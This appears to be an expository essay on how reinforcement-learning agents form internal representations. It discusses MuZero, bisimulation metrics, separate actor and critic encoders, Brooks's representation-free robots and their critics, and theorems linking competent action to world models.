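Training moves the predicted reward toward the reward the agent received, and the predicted policy toward the one the search produced at that point in the game. The target for the value is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. A small penalty discourages large weights. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the errors, so the encoder's features change in whatever way improves these predictions.

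MuZero doesn't reconstruct observations because its predictions of reward, value and policy don't require it to. Its loss also doesn't compare the latent state with an image or the true game state, so the encoder can discard the background without increasing the loss. But if games have different results, the encoder can't minimize the loss by producing the same output for every observation.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although it searched with a learned model instead of the game rules AlphaZero used. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent. It used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. A version designed to learn from less data reached 731% with 200 million frames, or about 39 days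 of play.

A further test shows that reward alone does not explain the result. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with DQN-style value learning and removed the search. On Ms. Pac-Man, this version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Both versions learned from the same game score, but in MuZero, search turned that score into a detailed target for every move. They suspect that this gives a stronger learning signal.

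Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero as an approximate case of value equivalence. They conjecture that it did well because it trains on many policies and functions, which together may come close to covering what planning requires.

### Bisimulation and the forgotten wall

Unlike value equivalence, which compares models, bisimulation compares states. Two states are bisimilar if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Applied to histories, this definition is essentially Hutter's exact condition for grouping them without loss. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) traces bisimulation to work from 1989.

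Exact matches are rare in a noisy world, so researchers use a distance instead. Echchahed and Castro give the standard form, which can be written as

d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ·W ]

R is the expected reward. W measures how different the next states are, as the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one set of outcomes into the other. Since W depends on d, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and repeats until they stop changing. The best achievable values of two states never differ by more than the resulting d, because the first term covers any difference in immediate reward and the second covers any difference in what comes later.

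For example, a robot might move left or right along a corridor of three squares. A door stands beside the right-hand square, and reaching that square earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. One end wall is red and the other is blue, and which end is red varies from day to day. Before the task ends, the robot can be in the left or middle square and the red wall can be at either end, so there are four possible states.

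The distance between the middle square on a red-left day and the middle square on a red-right day is 0, because each action earns the same reward and leads to the same place on both days. With γ at 0.9, the distance between the left and middle squares is 1.9. Moving right earns 0 from the left square and 1 from the middle, a gap of 1. It also leaves the robot either one step from the door or finished. Those two outcomes are 1 apart, which, discounted by γ, adds 0.9. The values of the two squares are 0.9 and 1, a much smaller difference than the guarantee allows, so states can be far apart by this measure and still have nearly equal values.

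An encoder that reproduces these distances gives both kinds of day the same latent state. That is ideal for reaching the door, because whatever the robot learns on a red-left day also applies on a red-right day.

Now suppose the goal becomes "find the red wall". The robot starts in the middle, and the task ends at whichever end it reaches first. If the encoder stays fixed and the two kinds of day are equally common, every policy finds the red wall half the time, whereas a robot that could distinguish the colours would always find it. More practice cannot help the policy, because the encoder does not pass the colour on to it. The camera still shows the colour, so retraining the encoder would solve the problem, but this would take new experience with the new reward. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, object more generally that reward-based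 representations may discard features that other tasks need.

This risk varies by method. MuZero's loss allows the encoder to discard information about the wall but does not push it to do so. A bisimulation loss trains the encoder to represent the two kinds of day similarly. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) does this deliberately, training an encoder so that distances between latent states match bisimulation distances.

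### Acting and valuing need different features

Reward can shape features through the choice of actions or through estimates of value. Many agents have both an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which helps the actor improve by estimating the value of its policy. The two often share an encoder. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the actor and critic need the same features.

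An agent that inspects parts on an assembly line illustrates the problem. It earns reward for accepting good parts and rejecting defective ones, and accepting a defective part ends the run. The actor needs only two latent states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic needs a latent state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left. That number doesn't reveal whether the current part is defective, so an agent with only the critic's features would do best to reject every part.

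Garcin and colleagues then trained three actor-critic algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 video games used to test whether agents can handle unseen levels. They trained each algorithm once with a shared encoder and once with separate encoders. They then estimated the mutual information between the latent states and four other quantities, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For PPO, a widely used algorithm, separating the encoders changed the mutual information as follows.

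| What the latent states reveal | Actor, compared with shared encoder | Critic, compared with shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Separate encoders also outperformed a shared encoder, even when the shared model had four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the gain.

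The critic's 324% increase is good evidence for the reward camp. A state's value depends on what follows it, so learning values can lead a network to learn which states follow which, even if it isn't trained to predict them. The actor lost nearly all of this information and played better. It also retained less information about which level it was in. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much worse an agent does on new levels than on its training levels, and the bound shrinks as the information about the level decreases.

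The actor's 37% increase in value information is harder to explain, because the separate actor no longer trains on values. Garcin and colleagues attribute it to the critic's estimates, which influence the actor to visit parts of the game where observations contain more information about value. The actor's encoder extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. Reward can therefore affect an agent's features by changing what the agent observes.

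Garcin and colleagues also tested MICo, a relative of bisimulation that arranges latent states by differences in value. Adding it to the actor's training generally lowered performance, whereas adding dynamics prediction tended to help two of the three algorithms. This is evidence against using value-based distances for every part of an agent, though the study covered only algorithms that learn solely from their current policy's experience.

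### When reward is rare

Before a robot's first delivery, bisimulation has the same weakness as Hutter's criterion. With no reward recorded, all states look bisimilar, so an encoder can give every image the same output. Echchahed and Castro report that sparse rewards can make such encoders unstable or cause them to collapse.

MuZero's success at Go does not answer this objection. Go gives no reward until the end of a game, but every game has a result, so even random play produces wins and losses to learn from, whereas a robot that moves its arm at random might never deliver a cup and so never get a reward.

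The usual reply is to add auxiliary predictions. Alongside the policy and value, the agent predicts something else from the same latent state, such as which action led from one observation to the next. The total loss becomes

L = L_reward + Σᵢ λᵢ·Lᵢ

where L_reward is the loss for the main task, Lᵢ is the error in each extra prediction and λᵢ is its weight. These errors adjust the encoder even when every reward is 0. Echchahed and Castro describe a bisimulation method that guards against collapse by adding action prediction and bonus rewards that the agent generates for itself. They also warn that no theory guarantees that an auxiliary prediction will help with the main task, and that the weights need careful tuning.

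Silver and colleagues respond similarly to the worry that reward provides too little information, by allowing an agent to use any other signal in its experience. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that reward alone should shape the features. Researchers who favour prediction have also moved towards a compromise. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss to a joint-embedding predictive model to suppress nuisance features, and plans in the resulting space.

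### One representation for all rewards

The other main objection is that features learned from one reward are too narrow for new goals. One reply is to train on many tasks. If the corridor robot learns both to reach the door and to find the red wall, its encoder has to keep the colour. Silver and colleagues expect a single reward to have a similar effect if the world is rich enough. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

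Training on more tasks does not help with a feature that none of them needed, and it leaves less room to simplify. Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and functions reduces this room until only the true model is left. A robot that is ready for any reward has to keep every distinction between states, because some possible reward depends on each one, so reward no longer helps it decide what to leave out. Any method said to produce one compact representation for all rewards must therefore limit which rewards it covers.

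One approach is to learn where policies lead and bring in the reward later. Let d(s′|s) be the share of discounted future time that a policy will spend in state s′ if it starts from s. For any reward r that depends on the state reached, the policy's value is

V(s) = Σ d(s′|s)·r(s′) / (1 − γ)

with the sum running over all states s′. An agent that knows d can work out how good the policy is for a new reward without trying it. This is the idea behind the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. A corridor robot that had learned where "go left" and "go right" lead on each kind of day could choose correctly as soon as someone named the red wall as its goal. Its states would have to include the colour, though. Bastankhah and colleagues add that such features depend on the policy that collected the data, and the method does not specify what that policy should be.

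Their own proposal relies on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its future. The agent practises a range of skills, and a second network predicts which skill it used from the starting state and a later state. Training favours skills that lead to recognisably different outcomes, so it needs no reward. The second network has separate encoders for the starting and later states.

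Bastankhah and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the first encoder merges states from which the agent can bring about the same outcomes, and the second merges states reached by the same behaviour. For example, if a door is locked half the time, the same actions lead to the locked door and the open one, so the second encoder merges those two states. The first keeps them apart because the agent has more options when the door is open. Bastankhah and colleagues report substantially higher reward with these features in tasks with severe visual noise. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* also removes reward, replacing the reward term in the bisimulation distance with one based on predicting actions.

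Bastankhah and colleagues call their method a more general, reward-free counterpart of bisimulation. But it keeps only features that affect what the agent can bring about, and some goals depend on other features. In their own example, the first encoder merges two identical maze positions whose walls are different colours. A robot with only these features could learn to go to either end of the corridor on command, but the features would not indicate which end was red.

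## The case against internal representations

Around 1990, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a robot has little use for a stored description of its surroundings if it can look again whenever it needs to. A robot whose encoder has discarded the colour of a wall, for example, can still look at the wall through its camera. If Brooks is right, it matters much less whether prediction or reward should shape the stored description.

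### From slow robots to a radical hypothesis

Brooks was reacting to the mobile robots of the previous two decades, which he describes in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). Robots such as Shakey, built at the research institute SRI, sensed the room, built a model of it, planned a path inside the model, and then followed the path. The builders simplified the rooms and used the most powerful computers available, yet the robots were extremely slow and spent most of their computing time on perception and modelling. Small changes could also make them fail. For example, shadows that moved with the sun confused a Stanford robot called the CART about its own position.

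Brooks (1991) concluded in *Intelligence Without Representation* that explicit representations get in the way of simple, insect-like intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. He based this on robots that his group had built without such representations. A stored model of a kitchen goes out of date when someone moves a chair, but a robot that looks at the kitchen sees where the chair is now. Because most of the kitchen stays the same from one moment to the next, the robot can look again whenever it needs information instead of storing it.

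The hypothesis extends this to intelligence in general, holding that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building "the bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems. In his lecture notes *Brooks*, Rapaport (2003) points out that this wording may leave room for representation in language, problem solving, reasoning and memory. But in *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks denies that he privately thinks a hybrid is necessary. He believes his approach can account for all intelligence, including human intelligence, but says that whether he is right is an empirical question.

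Brooks uses evolutionary time to extend his argument from insects to people. Insects have existed for more than 400 million years, and people have been writing for about 5,000. Evolution took far longer to perfect perception and movement than to add the activities people usually call intelligent, so Brooks infers that perception and movement are the hard part and that engineers should start with them.

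This is a reasonable argument about where to start, but it has little bearing on representation. Perception could be the hard part because it requires good representations. The time evolution took is also a poor measure of difficulty. Kirsh (1991) suggests in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* that higher mental skills developed quickly because language let people pass on what they had learned, which is much faster than passing on genes. If so, the short time is not evidence that those skills are a small addition to what insects have.

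### Allen and Herbert

Brooks's subsumption architecture is a network of small finite state machines. Each machine has a few internal states and switches between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The messages are small numbers, typically 8 or 16 bits. The machines form layers, and each layer links sensors to motors and produces its own behaviour.

The first such robot, Allen, found its way by sonar. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes three layers:

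- avoid: treat every sonar echo as a force that pushes the robot away
- wander: move around the room
- explore: head for a distant place

The builders tested each layer on the robot before adding the next. A new layer suppresses some of the old network's inputs or inhibits some of its outputs, and the rest keeps running. If someone steps in front of Allen while it is heading for a far corner, the first layer steers it away. The third layer needs no information about people, and no part of the robot contains a floor plan.

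A later robot, Herbert, wandered through offices looking for soda cans, picked one up and returned with it to where the robot had started. Its programmers gave it no memory longer than three seconds and no internal messages between behaviours. When its laser scanner found a can, the robot turned until its arm faced the can, but it sent the arm no signal. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The fingers closed when anything broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can.

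Herbert used its hand as a memory to find its way back. While its fingers were apart, it followed rules such as turning left after going south through a door. Once they closed around a can, it switched to rules designed to retrace its path.

Brooks reports more than 100 successful pick-ups, tens of trials of finding cans, and many hours of navigation. The robot Herbert completed the whole task once, in a final run. Its chips worked loose about every 15 minutes, which made long runs difficult. The trials support the claim that behaviour can look purposeful without a stored plan, but they are weak evidence that Herbert could complete a full errand reliably.

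### What Brooks conceded

Brooks rejects explicit representations of goals and the traditional schemes of AI, in which a program manipulates symbols that stand for things in the world. But he allows partial models of the world, in which a layer extracts only the aspects relevant to its own task. Critics took him to mean that a robot needs no representation at all, and he calls this criticism invalid.

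Maja Matarić's robot Toto shows how much this allows. Toto followed walls around offices while one layer detected landmarks such as corridors. When the detector found a new landmark, an unused group of finite state machines assigned itself to it and linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. The groups exchanged messages to predict what Toto would meet next, then compared the predictions with what the detector found. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the group for the destination. The signal spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up the length of the path, until it reached the group for Toto's current location and indicated which way to go.

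Toto therefore has a representation, and even a world model in the broad sense, because it works out its location from its history and predicts what comes next. Allen's repulsive forces are features too, since they reduce many different sonar readings to a push in one direction. Accepting this means accepting most of step 3 in the argument for learned representations, that an agent needs a mapping that groups its histories. Brooks still denies that the agent needs one central description that all its behaviours use. Müller reads him the same way.

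The robots pose a more serious challenge to premise 4, that nobody can write the mapping by hand for complex observations. Brooks's group worked in unmodified offices, where visitors walked about and the lighting changed. Hand-written features worked there because the tasks required so little information about the scene. A real environment can be as easy to write features for as an Atari screen if the robot only has to avoid bumping into things.

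Some of the robots also learned. One with six legs learned to walk after about 20 trials per leg, using a belly switch that signalled when it had sagged to the floor. But its designers had supplied the leg behaviours, and the robot learned only when to activate them. Brooks acknowledges that his group had not yet got a robot to learn new behaviours. The designers therefore had to do more work for every new kind of task, which is why Konidaris doubts that hand design can produce a general-purpose robot.

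### Perceiving as acting

The psychologist James J. Gibson had already argued that animals can perceive what to do without first building an inner model. He called the actions that an animal's surroundings make possible "affordances". Depending on its size, an animal may be able to pass through a gap or sit on a ledge. Gibson thought animals perceive these possibilities directly as they move, without first identifying objects and inferring their uses. Kirsh gives the example of flies, which find landing sites from the way texture streams across their field of view.

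The geometry of an approaching object shows why this can work. An object of width s at distance d covers an angle of about s/d in the image. If it approaches at a constant speed v, that angle grows at a rate of s·v/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(s/d) / (s·v/d²) = d/v

which is the time until contact. An object that covers 2 degrees and is growing by half a degree per second will arrive in about four seconds, whatever its size or distance. A robot can brake on this signal without knowing what is coming or how far away it is.

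The ratio is still a feature in the broad sense, because the robot has to compute it from a changing image. Gibson showed that a useful feature can be much simpler than a three-dimensional model, but Kirsh complains that the theory doesn't explain how an agent extracts it. A robot retracing its steps, for instance, has to recognise from behind an object that it first saw from the front.

Kirsh also thinks that Gibson stretched the idea of affordances too far by claiming that people can perceive that a post box affords posting letters. A child may refrain from hitting a dog because it would hurt the dog, although nothing in the dog's appearance shows that it can feel pain.

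In 2001, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed a sensorimotor account of vision, in which seeing is a skill that involves practical mastery of how sensory input changes with movement. On this account, seeing that a plate is round partly means knowing how its outline would change as one walked around the table. Müller quotes Noë's later statement that perception is "something we do" and mentions his example of people born blind whose eyesight was restored. Their eyes worked, but they failed to see much in the ordinary sense. According to Noë, this is because seeing requires understanding visual impressions.

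This account rules out the inner picture, but it does not clearly rule out world models in the broad sense. Someone who knows how an image will change when they move knows what follows from an action, even if they can express that knowledge only by moving well. The account fits latent prediction better than reconstruction. It also suggests that a system that only watches will miss something, which experiments comparing active and passive learners can help test.

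### When the present scene is not enough

Kirsh agrees with Brooks that much intelligent behaviour requires no reasoning. In a jigsaw puzzle, the piece and the gap determine whether a placement is correct, and one correct placement never prevents another. The player can therefore choose each placement by looking, without planning ahead. Kirsh calls such behaviour situation-determined. This behaviour works only if the agent can perceive enough cues and its choices have no irreversibly bad consequences.

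He lists five kinds of activity that often fail this test:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers
- using information from another point of view, as in following a new recipe
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs
- creative activities, including much of language use

Making tea for guests combines both kinds of behaviour. Perception can guide the pouring and stirring, but the person making the tea cannot tell from the kettle how many guests are in the next room. Someone loading the tray must also consider which items are still to come and whether the stack will fall on the way to the parlour.

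Toto is a partial answer to this objection, because it can head for a landmark it cannot see. Brooks can add that Herbert got home without remembering its route. But Toto's map is for navigation and Herbert's rules were specific to its task, so neither robot shows how to compare two plans for a tray.

Kirsh's argument about learning is harder to answer. If a robot finds cola cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circular surface, its skill does not transfer to a coffee cup, because the two objects differ in almost every low-level detail and are alike only under a more abstract description. The example illustrates the first premise of the argument for representations, that an agent learns only from cases it can treat as alike. Brooks can add another layer for cups, but then the designer, not the robot, has noticed the similarity.

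He also disputes the claim that consulting organised memory is too slow for most actions. Someone composing a sentence apparently uses concepts to choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds.

Kirsh's conclusion is stronger than these examples justify. He says that a household robot will at least sometimes need symbolic representations, which it can combine and manipulate. The examples support a need for memory, abstraction and looking ahead, but symbols may not be the only way to provide them. Dreamer's latent state can track a hidden cup, and MuZero searches through future moves, although their designers did not give them symbols for cups or chess pieces. Kirsh himself allows that a system might have concepts without containing structures one could readily identify as symbols.

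### A robot made of software

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, objected to Brooks's reliance on physical robots. His *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI, even for researchers who want complete agents in real environments. An operating system is also a real environment, and experiments in it are cheaper.

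*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a software agent, or "softbot", called Rodney. It senses by running commands that report on the computer's files and acts by running commands that change them. Users give it explicit goals, a planner works out how to achieve them, and a "model manager" stores its beliefs. Rodney does not fit Müller's description of softbots, which groups them with Brooks's robots as lacking models and central control.

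In some ways, Rodney's environment supports Brooks's argument. No agent can have a complete list of the files on every connected machine, and the information it does have soon goes out of date as people rename and delete files. Rodney therefore looks up information while it is still planning. But it also marks each proposition as true, false or unknown, so it can work out what it needs to look up. Herbert had no such record and had to wander until a can came into view.

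An agent may also need to represent its goal. A user who wants to delete the file called "core-dump" might first ask Rodney to find it. Rodney could satisfy that description by renaming the user's paper "core-dump", and the next command would then destroy the paper. The file system alone would not reveal the mistake, because it would contain a file with the right name. To prevent this, Etzioni and colleagues mark some goals as things to find out without changing them.

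Rodney shows that an agent can use an explicit, incomplete model in a changing environment, but not that a robot could build such a model from camera images, a task that took up much of Shakey's time. A command that lists files, by contrast, returns their names as ready-made symbols. Etzioni considers it an advantage that software avoids problems such as sensor noise, but Brooks considers those problems the main test.

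### Müller's defence

Müller defends a version of Brooks's programme by changing its subject. He distinguishes information, which anyone can infer from a thing's causes, from representation, which has the function of standing for something. His example is a rock hanging from a tree at an Australian club, with a sign explaining that when the rock is wet, it is raining. Any wet rock carries the same information. A thermometer differs because its makers gave it the function of indicating temperature. It can perform that function badly, so on this usage a representation, unlike information, can be false.

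Müller then argues that traditional AI programs have no more representation than Brooks's robots do. A number in a program's memory may represent a location to the programmer, but that does not make it represent anything to the program. If so, the real difference is that Brooks rejects central control. Müller thinks AI without a central controller could be promising for intelligent action in general, though not for conscious agents, which he believes need a central "I".

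The engineering record Müller cites is less encouraging. According to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, subsumption robots fail when they have to combine sensor data over time in complicated ways. Their tasks are hard to change, and their behaviour becomes harder to understand as the number of interacting parts grows. Commercial robots at the time typically used such reactive control only in their lowest layer. Müller replies that cognitive science may stop treating people as central processors of representations, in which case AI need not copy that design. His reply leaves open the possibility of a decentralised robot, but it does not show how one would plan or use language.

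### Does an end-to-end network vindicate Brooks?

A network trained end to end, such as the Atari-playing DQN, learns the whole path from observation to action. DQN has no planner, no explicit goal and no separate world model, and its designers gave it no symbols for the objects on the screen. In these respects it resembles the kind of system Brooks wanted.

DQN's structure is quite different from Allen's, however. Allen ran several behaviours in parallel, with no common description of the room. DQN chooses every action from the output of one shared layer, which is more centralised than anything in Allen. The lack of a box labelled "world model" in a designer's diagram is also weak evidence of what the network has learned in training.

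DQN does compute features, so the open question is whether a trained network contains a shared model of its surroundings or, as Brooks would expect, separate partial models tied to particular behaviours. Tests on a kitchen robot trained end to end could help answer this question.

Researchers might start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a cup's position from the internal activity of a robot's neural network. Success would show that the information is present, but a wet rock also carries information about the weather. To test whether the network uses the information about the cup, they could alter the activity so that the probe reads "left" while the cup stays on the right. If the robot's arm then reaches left, the internal state is standing in for the cup and has caused an error, as a false representation would.

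Researchers could also hide the cup for longer than the network's input window. A network that receives only the last four frames would then have no information about where the cup was, and neither would Herbert after three seconds. If a network with memory still reached for the right place, it would be relying on something it had stored.

A further test could distinguish a shared model from several partial ones. The robot might use the cup's position to grasp it, steer around it and point a camera at it. If one change to the internal activity redirected all three behaviours consistently, that would be evidence for a common representation. Brooks's account would fit better if each behaviour had its own estimate, which could be changed without affecting the others. The answer could differ between networks, and researchers have begun to use such probes and interventions to study network internals.

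Watching a robot's behavior is a poor way to tell whether it uses internal representations. Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps, but Brooks could say that it did neither because his group had designed its circuits. Training a network leaves no comparable record of what each part does. Researchers therefore have to examine the network's internal activity or prove that some kinds of competence require a model. A theorem since offered against Brooks is meant to provide such a proof.

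## Whether competent action proves an internal model

If no agent could act competently without an internal model, an agent's competence would prove that it had one. Researchers could then infer the model from a network's behavior without examining its internal activity. Several theorems are meant to show that competence requires a model, and they support a selection argument. Training keeps whatever performs well, so if performing well across many tasks requires a model, training will produce one even if the designers never planned it.

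The strength of this argument depends on the definitions of "competence" and "model". The first theorem of this kind used such weak definitions of both that it proved very little.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that controlling anything well requires making a model of it, and that a successful and efficient brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment. In their setting, an outcome Z depends on the state S of a system and the action R of a regulator. In a heated room, for example, S might be the weather, R the radiator setting and Z the indoor temperature.

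Conant and Ashby define a good regulator as one that makes the entropy of the outcomes Z as low as possible, so that Z varies as little as possible. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. Its action R is therefore a function of the system's state S, written R = h(S), and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

To prove this, suppose that in cold weather the regulator sometimes chooses a setting that gives 20 degrees and sometimes one that gives 18. It could then always lower the entropy by choosing more often whichever setting makes the overall frequencies of the two temperatures more unequal. For example, two outcomes that each occur half the time have an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 60% to 40% has 0.97 bits. If the entropy is already as low as possible, then all the settings the regulator uses in cold weather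 must give the same temperature, and it can use only one of them without changing the outcome.

This shows that a good regulator doesn't need to act at random, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title. h can give the same action in every state. A commenter on a repost of *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a regulator that could work to keep a city's streets clean but would sometimes fail by chance. If it does nothing, the streets will certainly fill with garbage. The outcome then never varies, so the idle regulator counts as good and as a model of the city. Another reader replied that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular, which is a fair reading of the paper but makes the result less interesting.

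John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper are perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system S, so a regulator that merely copies its input to its output also counts as a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but they consider these unnecessarily complex.

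Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that if the definition of "internal model" also covers systems that do not use one, a proof that every good agent meets the definition is no evidence that agents need internal models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. Because this result is about how an observer can describe an agent, it is compatible with Brooks's view of his robots.

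### A controller that has to remember

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator receives evidence about the state instead of the state itself, and it tries to maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same probabilities for every state, they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it worked out the probability of each state and then chose an action from those probabilities alone. But a network that went straight from evidence to action could behave identically, so this stage still doesn't prove that the regulator contains a model.

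The second stage adds a delay. The regulator sees X, stores some information M, and only later receives a second input Y that determines which problem it has to solve. It then has to act using only M and Y.

For example, a robot might look around a kitchen in the morning and receive its orders in the evening. On some mornings the evidence makes it 90% likely that the cup is behind the left door of a cupboard, and on others 60%. If the order is always "open the likelier door", the robot can store "left" on both kinds of morning. But suppose that under some orders the robot earns 1 for opening the correct door, loses 3 for opening the wrong one, and gets 0 for leaving both shut. When the cup is 90% likely to be on the left, opening that door is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. At 60% it is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the robot should leave both doors shut. It can make the right choice on both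 kinds of morning only if its memory M differs between them.

Wentworth generalises this. If any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions under at least one possible order, then M must be different for each set. If M also holds as little information as possible, it differs only when the probabilities do, so it must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities over states given X, however it encodes them. These probabilities are a belief state, which earlier sections described as sufficient for any reward that depends on the state.

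This result bears directly on representation because M is a summary that the agent uses in place of what it saw. But the result depends largely on the requirement that storing information carry a penalty. Without that penalty, a robot with unlimited memory could keep the whole morning's video, which would contain all the information in the belief state without the robot having extracted any of it. The result also requires exactly optimal decisions and an unusually varied set of orders. One reader of Wentworth's post applied the argument to neural networks and expected a well-trained network to contain a part that compresses the information in X and stores it for later use with Y. The reader conceded that real training data may not be varied enough for every difference in probabilities to matter. In that case, the reader expects this part to store only what has affected the network's performance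 so far.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) address the question using a more demanding sense of "model". They present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model.

The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it chooses each action based on a goal and the history so far. It observes the full state of the environment and never chooses at random. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

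The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states or take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and its depth n is the number of goals in the sequence. A composite goal is achieved by completing any one of several sequential goals. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out each step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

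Richens and colleagues measure competence by a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.05, this agent must succeed at least 76% of the time. They define a world model as an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

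The theorem states that anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate such a model from it, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.05, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.066 for a goal sequence of depth 101 and at most 0.0066 at depth 10,001. Making the sequence about a hundred times longer therefore makes the bound ten times tighter.

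Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. With δ at 0.95, the agent may succeed only a twentieth as often as the best possible agent. The bound is then 0.29 at a depth of 101 but falls to 0.029 at a depth of 10,001, so even this poor agent's policy contains a fairly accurate model. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot learn to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model.

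### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof describes a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a wet cup and succeeds with probability P. To find P, an experimenter offers the robot a composite goal with two options. It can raise its left arm and then succeed at most k times in m tries, or raise its right arm and then succeed more than k times in m tries. It has to return to the starting position between tries. Raising an arm only serves to show which option the robot has chosen.

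Since the robot can always get back to the starting position eventually, its chance of achieving either option depends only on P. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. For ten tries and P = 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than k |
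| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k |

The experimenter raises k from 0 and notes when the robot switches arms. An optimal robot switches at k = 3, so the experimenter estimates P as 3/10. The robot would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.26 and 0.36, so ten tries give only a rough estimate.

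An imperfect robot can switch at the wrong point, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. With a failure rate of 0.05, it may take the worse option only if that option's chance is at least 95% of the better one's. The ratio is 62% at k = 2 and 54% at k = 3, so this robot also has to switch at 3. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

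The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Around the switching point, the option the robot takes must have at least 1 − δ times the chance of the other. The two chances add up to 1, so the first is at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). The probability that a random count lands t or more standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1+t²), by a standard inequality due to Chebyshev, and the same bound holds below the average. Together, these bounds give t² ≤ 1/(1−δ). The average number of successes is mP and its standard deviation is √(mP(1−P)), so dividing the largest possible distance by m gives an error of at most √(P(1−P)/(m(1−δ))). Each try adds two steps to the goal and the first action adds one, so substituting m = (n−1)/2 gives the formula in the theorem.

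The proof therefore only requires the robot to do well at one family of either-or goals for each transition, with one goal for each value of k. This is a much weaker requirement than competence at every goal.

The assumptions are still strong. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which fails in a kitchen because the robot cannot restore a cup it has dropped and broken. The bound is also loose for rare events. If a handle comes off once in a thousand tries, the permitted error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.05 is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. A robot could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence even if nothing in its policy reflected that handles come off. Richens and colleagues accept this, and say that agents with limited horizons need only learn the more common transitions.

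### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of data, and then extracted a model from each agent's policy.

With goals of up to depth 600, the mean error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.155 for the agents trained on the least data to 0.031 for those trained on the most. For the best-trained agents, most of the improvement from longer goals came by depth 50, with the error falling from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.032 at depth 100. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own limited knowledge, which further queries could not improve.

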